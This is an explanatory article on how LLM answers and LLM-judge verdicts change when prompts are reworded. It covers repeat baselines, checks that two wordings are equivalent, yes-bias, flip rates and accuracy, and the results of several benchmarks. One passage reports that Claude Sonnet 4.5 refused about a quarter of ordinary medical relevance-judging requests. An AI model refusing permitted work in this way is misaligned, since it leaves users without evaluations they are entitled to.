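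Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, give the general form for any number of answer options. If option $k$ has probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, the excess is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Two different prompts hardly ever produce exactly the same probabilities, so the true excess is almost always above zero. A statistically significant excess therefore shows mainly that the sample was large enough to detect it. Researchers learn more by choosing the smallest excess that would matter and testing whether the true excess is larger.

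Comparing majority votes also reduces the effect of randomness. Yagubyan ran two versions of the judging instructions 20 times each on 10 tasks, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. This comparison needs a baseline too. If a judge is equally likely to give either of two verdicts on a task, two sets of 20 runs with the same wording will produce opposite majorities about a third of the time. One version also told the judge to think step by step, which may change more than the wording.

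### Twenty-five judges, measured against themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues built a benchmark in which the repeat baseline is part of the design. It has 880 items from existing collections with human labels, divided into four tasks:

- factuality: whether a statement is correct (250 items);
- coherence: how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 (250 items);
- relevance: which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19 (250 items);
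- preference: which of two responses is better (130 items).

Each item comes with two instructions meant to be equivalent. One factuality item might use "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for YES or NO. The text to be judged stays the same. Each judge answers each item four times, twice under each instruction.

The 25 judges, served by six providers, included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, several DeepSeek V4 models and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B. None was from OpenAI. All ran at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept the setting.

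Bellibatlu and colleagues report agreement rather than flips, so their results are negative when rewording lowers agreement. Their results are below, converted to excess flip rates and averaged over judges.

| Task | Judges included | Excess flip rate (points) | 95% interval, resampling items by source | Approximate 95% interval, grouping judges by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 | 16.7 to 19.1 | 11 to 25 |
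| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 3 to 9 |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 | 4.0 to 6.6 | 2 to 7 |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 | 3.0 to 4.6 | 1 to 6 |

The narrower intervals account for the many items that share a source. The 250 relevance items, for example, cover only 50 topics. These intervals come from a separate calculation with slightly different averages (17.9, 5.8, 5.2 and 3.8 points) and treat this set of judges as fixed. The wider intervals follow from the published standard errors and are the relevant ones for conclusions about other judges.

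Coherence has the largest excess, partly because it has five possible answers. Most of the changes were between neighbouring ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted only changes between a low rating (1 to 3) and a high one (4 or 5), the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That is still larger than the excess for factuality, though a different cut-off would have given a different figure.

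### Judges that disagree with themselves

Temperature 0 didn't make every judge repeatable. Four of them gave very different results on coherence:

| Judge | Flips after rewording | Flips on repeating | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 0.0% | 33.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.0% | 9.8% | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.2 |

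DeepSeek V4 Flash changed more of its ratings than any other judge in the table, whether or not the instruction had been reworded. Judged by its excess alone, it looks almost unaffected by wording, but it is a poor choice for a user who needs a dependable rating.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts. They explain that rewording can't lower a judge's agreement as much if it was low to begin with. For yes/no items with a repeat flip rate of $r$, the excess can't exceed $1 - 2r$. At the 90% cut-off this limit is 80%, far above any excess they found, so it can't be the main problem. A more important problem is that randomness pulls probabilities towards the middle, as in the example with different temperatures. This brings $a$ and $b$ closer together, and squaring the difference shrinks it further.

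The rule excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, 6 of them on coherence. The rule isn't neutral, because the repeat flip rate is also part of the result. Without it, the excess falls from 18.1 to 15.8 points for coherence, rises from 3.4 to 3.9 for relevance, and barely changes for the other two tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule favours their main finding. They introduced it after a pilot run in which a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and made the effect disappear.

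Unreadable replies can also lower repeat agreement, even when the model isn't undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the relevance requests, probably because the passages were medical, and many of its other replies didn't contain a verdict the software could read. The study left out the refusals but counted the unreadable replies as disagreements. The model's repeat agreement was 68.5% under one instruction and 89.3% under the other, so much of the apparent effect of wording may come from how often the software could read the replies.

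*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar correction for models that judge whether other models have followed a safety policy. Bellibatlu and colleagues say they count changed verdicts only where these exceed the judge's own variation on repeated prompts.

### Judges from the same company

The 25 judges come from only eight companies, and Alibaba made seven of the judges. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. The seven Alibaba results are therefore not independent.

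Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by the company that trained them, which made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. They had set 2 points as the smallest excess that matters in practice, though only after seeing one judge's results. All four tasks exceeded this threshold when they treated the judges as independent. With grouping, coherence and factuality still exceeded it, preference fell just short after a correction for testing four tasks, and relevance fell clearly short. Rewording may still matter for preference and relevance, but the data don't establish that it does.

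An earlier version of the study tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge. The three had similar results because they were related. Among the 19 judges coherent enough to include in the new version, the most and least stable differ by 27 points, while the median judge varies by 14.6 points across the four tasks. The new version withdraws the claim and the earlier conclusion that rewording has no meaningful effect on factuality.

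The old version had also described the newest models as the least consistent. In the new results, Gemini 3.7 Flash is the steadiest of the 16 judges that had usable results on every task, while Llama 4 Scout, which is also fairly recent, is the least steady. Age, size and manufacturer vary together too much in this sample to separate their effects. Comparing three sizes of Qwen 3 gives a cleaner test of size alone, and the larger models weren't consistently steadier. On relevance, the excess was 3.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.4 for the 14-billion one and 3.6 for the 32-billion one.

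Results for individual judges are much less certain than the averages. In 36 of the 87 usable combinations, the measured excess was smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.

### The same judge inside an agent harness

An *agent harness* is software that runs a model as part of a larger system, usually adding its own instructions and controlling the settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through a harness that sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let the researchers set the temperature.

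| Task | Access | Flips after rewording | Flips on repeating | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | direct | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.4 |
| Factuality | harness | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0 |
| Coherence | direct | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.6 |
| Coherence | harness | 44.0% | 31.6% | 12.4 |
| Relevance | direct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 5.8 |
| Relevance | harness | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.9 |
| Preference | direct | 10.4% | 3.5% | 8.1 |
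| Preference | harness | 13.1% | 11.9% | 1.2 |

(For relevance and preference, the excess uses only one order of the two texts, so it doesn't always equal the difference between the other columns.)

In the harness, the judge changed its verdict more often both after a rewording and when nothing had changed. The repeat flip rate rose by more than the flip rate after rewording, so the excess, which is the difference between them, was smaller on every task, by between 40% and 86%. The smaller excess makes the judge seem less sensitive to wording, so someone who relied on it alone would choose the harness, even though the harness makes the verdicts less dependable.

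Unreadable replies and differences between prompts can't explain the noise, because the software read every reply and the repeated prompts were identical. The harness might have used a higher temperature, or the other 49 items in a batch might have influenced each verdict, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same harness, a later Claude Opus model changed 1% of its factuality verdicts on repeated prompts, but 15% of its coherence ratings. The harness may mainly affect items on which the model is already undecided. Only one model was tested both ways, and with a single harness, so the effects may differ in size on other systems. A team that uses a judge inside a harness would need to measure its flip rates there for both repeated and reworded prompts.

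### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. The paper had described its 75 items as coming from established benchmarks, but they were written into the program's code. In every comparison of two texts, the right answer came first, so a judge that always chose the first text would have seemed perfectly accurate and stable. Most judges did get a perfect stability score on these tasks.

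The third fault was in one of the factuality instructions, which asked whether a response contained errors, so NO meant the response was accurate. In the other instructions YES meant accurate, so a judge that answered both kinds of instruction correctly appeared to have flipped. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which showed that the fault lay in the instruction.

A repeat baseline would not have exposed either of these last two faults. A judge that always picks the first text does so on every run, so its repeat flip rate and its excess are both zero. A judge that correctly answers NO to the reversed question will also do so on every run, so its repeat flip rate is zero and the excess includes the entire false effect.

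The current version presents each pair of texts in both orders. An automatic check confirms that both instructions for an item ask for the same set of answers in the same direction, but it can't establish that they ask for the same judgement. The benchmark uses 40 pairs of instructions, and no independent person or model rated them for this release.

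## Do the two wordings really ask the same question?

A flip counts against a model only if three things are the same for both wordings: the meaning of the question, the answers the model can choose from, and the way the researcher turns the model's reply into a verdict. If any of these changed, the two answers may differ without contradicting each other.

### Small words that change the question

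Suppose a post on the health forum recommends two remedies, only one of which has official approval. The right answer to "Is every remedy in this post unapproved?" is no, but the right answer to "Is it true that not every remedy in this post is approved?" is yes. The two questions use almost the same words, but the negation applies to a different part of each, which linguists call a difference in *scope*.

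Quantifiers (words such as *any*, *some* and *all*) can cause a similar problem. If one of the five claims in a post needs a source, the answer to "Does any claim in this post need a source?" is clearly yes. But "Do the claims in this post need a source?" could refer to all five or only some, so either answer is defensible. A question can also contain a *presupposition*, an assumption built into its wording. For example, adding "misleading" to "Should I remove this post?" gives "Should I remove this misleading post?", which presupposes that the post is misleading. A model that switches to yes may only be accepting the moderator's description of the post.

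Near-synonyms can also change the question. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, put 40 statements to eight models and asked in five ways whether they agreed. It banned words such as "true" and "acceptable" from the questions, because a person can think a statement is true without approving of it. Under these restrictions, answers to two different wordings disagreed 7.00% of the time, compared with 4.17% for two identical requests. The share of cases with any disagreement was 4.25 points higher across three wordings than across three identical requests, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 7.47. When the calculation resampled whole models, the interval widened to between −0.53 and 8.97, which includes zero. Careful rewording probably caused some flips in these models, but eight models are too few to show that it would do so in others.

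### Checking for equivalence

The most convenient check is to ask a second model whether two wordings mean the same thing, but this fails if that model misreads them. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) notes that negation words are known to affect models' predictions, and a checker that overlooks a *not* would wrongly judge the two questions about remedies to be equivalent. A model that answers both correctly would then appear to flip, while one that also overlooks the *not* would give both the same answer and have its mistake counted as consistency.

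An *entailment test* uses a program trained to decide whether one sentence must be true if another is. The researcher turns the questions into statements and runs the test in both directions. "The post consists of medical advice" entails "The post contains medical advice", but not the reverse, so this pair fails, though it might have passed a test in only one direction.

Even a perfect entailment test would miss differences that don't affect whether a statement is true, such as a "right?" at the end. It can also miss whether a rewording still fits its context. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, which rewords answer options, includes the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" It changed one option from "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The two phrases describe the same things, but the question asks for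 two terms, and both human annotators rejected the new version.

Human readers are the best check available, but they usually see only a sample. In one study, the annotators were its own authors, and they accepted 19 of 20 English rewordings, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) added attention checks that required annotators to pick out a particular word from each question. These checks catch people who don't read the question, but not those who read it and miss a difference in scope.

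Annotators for Faghih and colleagues accepted between 92% and 98% of the rewordings they read. Even a few faulty rewordings can have a large effect on the any-flip rate. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning, independently of one another, an item with eight rewordings has a 34% chance of containing at least one. Not every faulty rewording causes a flip, but an any-flip rate of 10% could come largely from faulty rewordings.

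Researchers can also reword questions by rule. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models with changes to vocabulary and sentence structure designed to keep each sentence true under the same conditions. This gives more control over the meaning but limits the test to the kinds of change that someone has written a rule for.

### "Is it wrong?" and "Is it acceptable?"

A model that judges an action to be wrong should answer yes to "Is it wrong?" and no to "Is it acceptable?" A researcher who compares only the words yes and no would count these consistent answers as a flip. The reversed instruction that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew had this fault. The researcher has to convert each answer into a verdict on the action and then compare the verdicts.

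A problem remains after the conversion. Some models favour the word yes whatever the question, so they sometimes say that an action is both wrong and acceptable. Asking both forms of every question makes this visible. Suppose the moderator does so for 100 posts:

| | "Does it follow the rules?" Yes | "Does it follow the rules?" No |
|---|---|---|
| **"Does it break the rules?" Yes** | 16 | 30 |
| **"Does it break the rules?" No** | 50 | 4 |

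The model is consistent on 80 posts and contradicts itself on 20. If it had no preference for either word and were merely undecided, double yeses and double noes would be equally likely. For a post that it judges to break the rules with probability $w$, each has a probability of $w(1-w)$. The surplus of 12 double yeses is therefore a sign of a lean towards yes. If $d_{yes}$ and $d_{no}$ are the shares of items with a double yes and a double no, then

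$$\text{share of yes answers} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{d_{yes} - d_{no}}{2}$$

Here the model says yes 56% of the time, which is 6 points above an even split. It judges that 46% of the posts break the rules when asked the first question, and 34% when asked the second. If its lean toward yes is equally strong on both questions, the lean raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, and averaging the two to get 40% cancels it out.

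This works only if exactly one of the two descriptions must apply. A post can be neither helpful nor harmful, so a model that answers no to both "Is it helpful?" and "Is it harmful?" has not contradicted itself.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, mostly used direct negations, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". They asked 14 LLM judges both forms of 3,300 questions about truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a reply gives usable help with something prohibited. In the selected results below, the lean appears to be measured from an even split.

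| Judge | Contradictions, average of four tasks | Lean towards yes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, though the larger models leaned only slightly. The two small models at the bottom contradicted themselves about equally often, but for different reasons. Qwen 2.5 3B strongly preferred no. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no preference overall, so a general yes-bias can't explain its contradictions. It may have leaned in opposite directions on different tasks, or it may have overlooked the negation. A model that reads "non-toxic" as "toxic" gives the same answer to both wordings, so it contradicts itself on every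 item without favouring yes or no. On grammar, Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 91.55% of the items, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

### A result that reverses when both forms are compared

People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using 3,394 English questions about legal texts. Each question had a neutral form with two named options, and several yes/no forms. One asked whether the model agreed that the first option was right, and another asked whether it disagreed. Braun concluded that the models tended to answer no, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Misread replies can't explain the pattern, since 99.4% of the yes/no replies were a single word.

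The published counts point to a different conclusion. A consistent model that agrees with 40% of the claims should disagree with the other 60%, so its rates of yes answers under the two wordings should add up to 100%.

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree ...?" | Yes to "Do you disagree ...?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
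| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models said yes too often. Llama 3.3 70B must have both agreed and disagreed with the same claim on at least 30% of the questions.

The conclusions differ because the baselines differ. On the neutral form, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. Saying no to "Do you disagree?" supports the first option, so a consistent GPT-4o would have said no 2,129 times. It said no only 1,476 times, which is a decrease. Braun found an increase in noes by comparing 1,476 with the 1,265 choices of the second option.

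All the yes/no forms moved every model from the first option towards the second. This could mean that models tend to reject a claim when asked to confirm it. It could also reflect a preference for the first item on a list, since the neutral form always named the first option first. Braun found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

### Phrases that invite agreement

In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) changed yes/no questions in four ways. They replaced a word with a synonym, replaced it with an antonym, added a phrase that seeks agreement, or added a stronger phrase of that kind. For the forum, "Is this post harmful?" might become "Is this post damaging?", "Is this post harmless?", "This post is harmful, isn't it?" or "Surely you agree that this post is harmful?"

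Many of the open-source and commercial models tested answered yes more often when the question was worded to invite agreement, and antonyms were especially disruptive. Some of these tendencies were already present after initial training on text, and later training did not fully remove them. Only the synonym, of the four changes, is meant to keep both the question and its expected answer the same. An antonym reverses the expected answer, so flips after one may come from a bias towards yes, an overlooked negation or a pair of words that aren't exact opposites.

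These phrases don't always make newer models agree. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 45 models on 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It compared a neutral question with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and did the same for Willow, so that a preference for one name would cancel out. The effect of "right?" ranged from 32 points more agreement to 32 points less. Between older and newer generations, the effect went from +4 to −28 for GPT models, from +7 to −32 for Claude and from +16 to −11 for Qwen.

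Changing one word can restore the agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" increased agreement in 103 of 106 models, by 27.3 points on average. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less after "right?" and 14 points more after "maybe?".

These shifts are large, but not all of them are failures. "Right?" adds information because it tells the model what the user thinks. "Maybe?" weakens the claim, and a model can consistently accept both that Luna might do and that Willow might do. The gap between the two endings fell to 20.6 points when the sentence claimed only that the user should go with Luna, which suggests that the content of the claim explains some of the gap.

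### How the answer is read

Changing the answer options can force a model to change its verdict. If one version of a survey offers five choices with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, and another offers four with no middle choice, a model that chose the middle has to give a different answer. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026) pairs 1,235 opinion questions with five reworded answer scales each, and its rewordings include changes in the number of options. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* replaces yes and no with true and false, which at least keeps the number of choices the same.

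Even with the same options, a researcher can misread the reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They kept the questions the same and changed the surrounding instructions in 12 ways. For example, one version labelled the options A to D, another labelled them 1 to 4, and one asked for a reply beginning "I have chosen option". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks.

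For the four open-weight models on multiple-choice tests, the usual method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Hua and colleagues instead let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They also give a range of 17 points for these scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is presumably a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the four models also became more stable, with its average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

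Scoring doesn't require an LLM judge. On MATH, a set of mathematical problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings nearly as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965 respectively.

This is strong evidence that bad scoring can exaggerate changes in accuracy. But a change in accuracy shows only the net effect of flips, and the study's own human check found many. Annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, written by Gemma 2 for three benchmarks and by GPT-4.1-mini for the others. All 12 versions got the same grade on only 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, but it is also an any-flip rate of 27% for correctness. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2's rate was 48%. These rates don't include changes from one wrong answer to another.

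With 12 versions, the pairwise rate is much lower. Hua and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 for the combined results. With two possible grades, this means that at most 9% of pairs disagreed. On MATH, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, not just the wording of the instructions.

Better scoring removes some apparent flips, but others remain even in studies with one-word answers, which leave little to misread. Almost all the contradictions in Braun's counts come from one-word replies. In *BiAxisBias*, models chose between two answers, and their choices still differed more often between wordings than between identical requests. Rewording also added flips in Bellibatlu and colleagues' yes/no factuality task.

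A model asked for a one-word answer may not give one. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that models often stopped following the requested answer format after a rewording, even at temperature 0. If the scoring software then records a wrong answer, the rewording has had a real effect, but it may have changed only the form of the reply.

### Rewording the options

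When a study infers a model's answer from probabilities, the wording of the options matters as much as the wording of the question. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an unusual phrase gets a low score even if the model has learned the fact it expresses. For this reason, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* uses a method called ParaEval, which keeps the best of up to six phrasings of each option.

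On a question about how to identify a mineral, a model with a billion parameters rejected the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", but chose it when ParaEval added the phrase "Streak test", to which the model assigned about 90 million times the probability of the original wording. Other flips went from right to wrong. On a different question, the model correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", but narrowly chose the wrong option when the two were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases". Its original success may have depended on the phrasing.

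Rewording only the correct option raised that model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, while rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Rewording only the correct option also helped larger models. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 72.4% and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 65.8% to 71.8%.

The researchers also trained two models on the same English documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. With the benchmark's own phrasing, the models scored 72.3% and 70.0% on ARC-Easy. With ParaEval, they scored 70.4% and 70.3%. This supports the claim that the original gap came from familiarity with certain phrases.

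However, ParaEval doesn't make a model steadier. Choosing the best phrasing tests whether the model favours the right answer when every option is worded to suit the model. According to the study, averaging over the phrasings would measure how well the model performs across all of them, which is closer to what someone who types only one phrasing needs to know.

### The wordings people actually use

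Strict filtering leaves only complete, carefully matched questions, but a moderator on the forum is more likely to type "med advice??" or "is this person telling people how to treat stuff". An equivalence check might well reject both, even though the moderator means the same rule and needs the same verdict.

Filtering can also make models look more consistent than they are. A model used to check the rewordings may reject valid ones that models find confusing, along with the faulty ones. An entailment test removes every pair of opposite questions, so the flip rate for the remaining pairs can't be used to detect a tendency to answer yes.

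With natural questions, the verdict again has to be interpreted from the answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models about moral disputes from Reddit with five open prompts, such as "What do you think about the narrator's actions in the situation described below?" An LLM judge extracted the verdicts, and the researchers checked the judge against human labels on 70 posts from each of two datasets. In most cases four of the five prompts led to the same verdict, which the researchers call relatively stable. But when one prompt out of five differs, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of prompts disagree, and some of those disagreements may arise because the judge misread an answer.

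A study can include ordinary wordings without counting every flip against the model. The researcher keeps all the questions collected from users and asks annotators who haven't seen the answers which pairs are equivalent. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are equivalent and 45 of those flip, while 40 of the other 100 flip. The flip rate is 5% for equivalent pairs and 8.5% overall. The 5% is the fairer measure of the model, but the forum's users will experience the 8.5%. A steadier model would reduce the 45 flips, but reducing the other 40 takes a clearer question, which the forum's owner could write once and give to every moderator.

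## How does a flip rate relate to accuracy?

Suppose the forum's owner labels 100 posts, and the moderator tries two wordings of the question on all of them. The model gets 90 posts right with each wording. If it misses the same ten posts both times, no verdicts change, but if it misses ten others with the second wording, 20 verdicts change.

### The limits set by two scores

Let $L$ be the share of items that go from right to wrong between the two wordings (losses) and $G$ the share that go from wrong to right (gains). The correctness flip rate $F_c$ is their sum, and the change in accuracy from $a$ to $b$ is their difference:

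$$F_c = G + L, \qquad b - a = G - L$$

Neither share can be negative, so $F_c$ is at least $|a-b|$. To find the upper limit, let $r$ be the share of items that are right on both wordings. Then $L = a - r$ and $G = b - r$, so $F_c = a + b - 2r$, which is largest when $r$ is as small as possible. If $a + b$ is below 100%, the two sets of right answers need not overlap and $r$ can be zero. Otherwise they must overlap on at least $a + b - 1$ of the items. This gives

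$$|a-b| \;\le\; F_c \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

| Accuracy on the two wordings | Possible correctness flip rate | Rate if the two sets of answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0 to 20% | 18% |
| 90% and 85% | 5 to 25% | 22% |
| 70% and 70% | 0 to 60% | 42% |
| 50% and 50% | 0 to 100% | 50% |
| 10% and 10% | 0 to 20% | 18% |

A flip rate of 15% is close to the worst possible result for a model that scores 90%, but fairly low for one that scores 50%. Like a very accurate model, a very inaccurate one can have only a few correctness flips, because it gives few right answers.

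Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, allow for this by dividing the variance of a model's grades into two parts. One part comes from differences between items, since some are harder than others, and the other from differences between versions of the same item. If an item is right on a share $p$ of its versions, the variance within it is $p(1-p)$. The chance that two randomly drawn versions get different grades is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice as much. The total variance is $A(1-A)$, where $A$ is the accuracy over all versions. So if the second part makes up a share $\Pi$ of the total, the pairwise correctness flip rate (counting draws of the same version twice) is

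$$2A(1-A)\,\Pi$$

Romanou and colleagues found that $\Pi$ could be as high as one half, which means a flip rate of 9% at 90% accuracy and 25% at 50% accuracy. They ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes some random variation. Their changes to the prompts included typos and stray spaces as well as rewordings.

Gains and losses can nearly cancel in practice. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, previews an unpublished study of school science questions in which one type of edit replaces a word with one easily confused with it. These edits changed about fifty of each model's answers but hardly changed its accuracy.

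### When one wrong answer replaces another

With yes/no questions, every flip is a correctness flip. With more possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which changes its judgement but not its score. If this happens on a share $W$ of the items, the full flip rate is $L + G + W$. Only the items that are right both times are certain not to flip, so the upper limit becomes $\min(1,\, 2-a-b)$. A model that scores 30% on both wordings can have correctness flips on at most 60% of the items, but it could change its answer on all of them. For a model that scores 90% on both wordings, the limit is 20% whether or not switches between wrong answers are counted.

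Faghih and colleagues measured both rates on the math problems in MATH-500. The table shows the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a problem give different results.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Disagreement between right and wrong | Disagreement between any two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 13% | 35% |
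| LLaMA-3 8B | 30.0% | 11% | 45% |

LLaMA-3 8B changes its answer more often than GPT-3.5, but mostly from one wrong number to another. It therefore looks slightly steadier than GPT-3.5 if we count only changes between right and wrong.

A flip rate and a change in accuracy don't show how often a model switches from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of altered prompt, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. The study concludes that Qwen switched between wrong answers more often. It may have, but the figures would be the same if Qwen had made the same number of these switches as GPT-4.1-Nano and gained more right answers. Separate counts of $L$, $G$ and $W$ are needed to settle the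 question.

### Thirteen models at the University of Maryland

Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared flips with accuracy on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. Each request to it included either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. The researchers discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then applied the two equivalence checks to the rest.

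Four language models graded the answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed, so the number of usable questions differs slightly from model to model.

The study reports accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over all wordings, the share of questions that a model got right on every wording, and the share that it got right on at least one. The results for five of the models on TruthfulQA are as follows.

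| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 23.1% |

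Across 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the average accuracy over wordings was never more than 7.3 points from the original accuracy. The mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the original answer differs from the majority answer across rewordings, was often several times the change in accuracy.

The most striking case is Qwen-3 1.7B, whose accuracy by majority vote was exactly the same as its original accuracy, even though the two results differed on 89 of 385 questions (23.1%). These counts can be recovered from the published percentages. The model got 65 questions right on the original wording, and the majority vote lost 22 of these and gained 22 others. The other 45 mismatches, about half, were switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. The true number of changed answers is probably higher, since a switch from one wrong answer to another isn't counted as a mismatch.

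As researchers add wordings, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording falls and the share it answers correctly in at least one rises, for the same reason that the any-flip rate rises. Both shares therefore apply only to the number of wordings tested. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of GSM8K mathematics questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly in every wording, 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another.

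Some of the flips on GSM8K may come from faulty rewordings. All 13 models averaged between 3.3 and 6.4 points below their original scores across wordings, although those original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. A few rewordings that accidentally changed the right answer would lower the models' scores by similar amounts, because nearly every model would be marked wrong on them. Human annotators rejected 7.6% of the GSM8K rewordings they read.

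Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only rewordings that GPT-5 had also approved. The mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. They take this as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on how strict the check is. Every model still had mismatches, but the stricter check affected some models much more than others. It removed about a third of GPT-4.1's mismatches and about half of GPT-4.1-mini's, but only 14% of those of Qwen-3 14B, which is about as accurate. The rewordings that led to the removed mismatches may have been faulty, or GPT-5 may also have rejected some that were valid but confusing.

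### Stable errors and stable refusals

On SimpleQA, the steadiest models were among the least accurate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 79.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 19.1% |

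LLaMA-3.1 8B's grade rarely changed because the model declined nearly every question, regardless of wording. Declining is sensible for a model that can't answer correctly, and users would probably prefer it to the behaviour of GPT-4.1-mini, which answered almost everything and was wrong four times out of five. But neither model's low mismatch rate is evidence of dependable knowledge.

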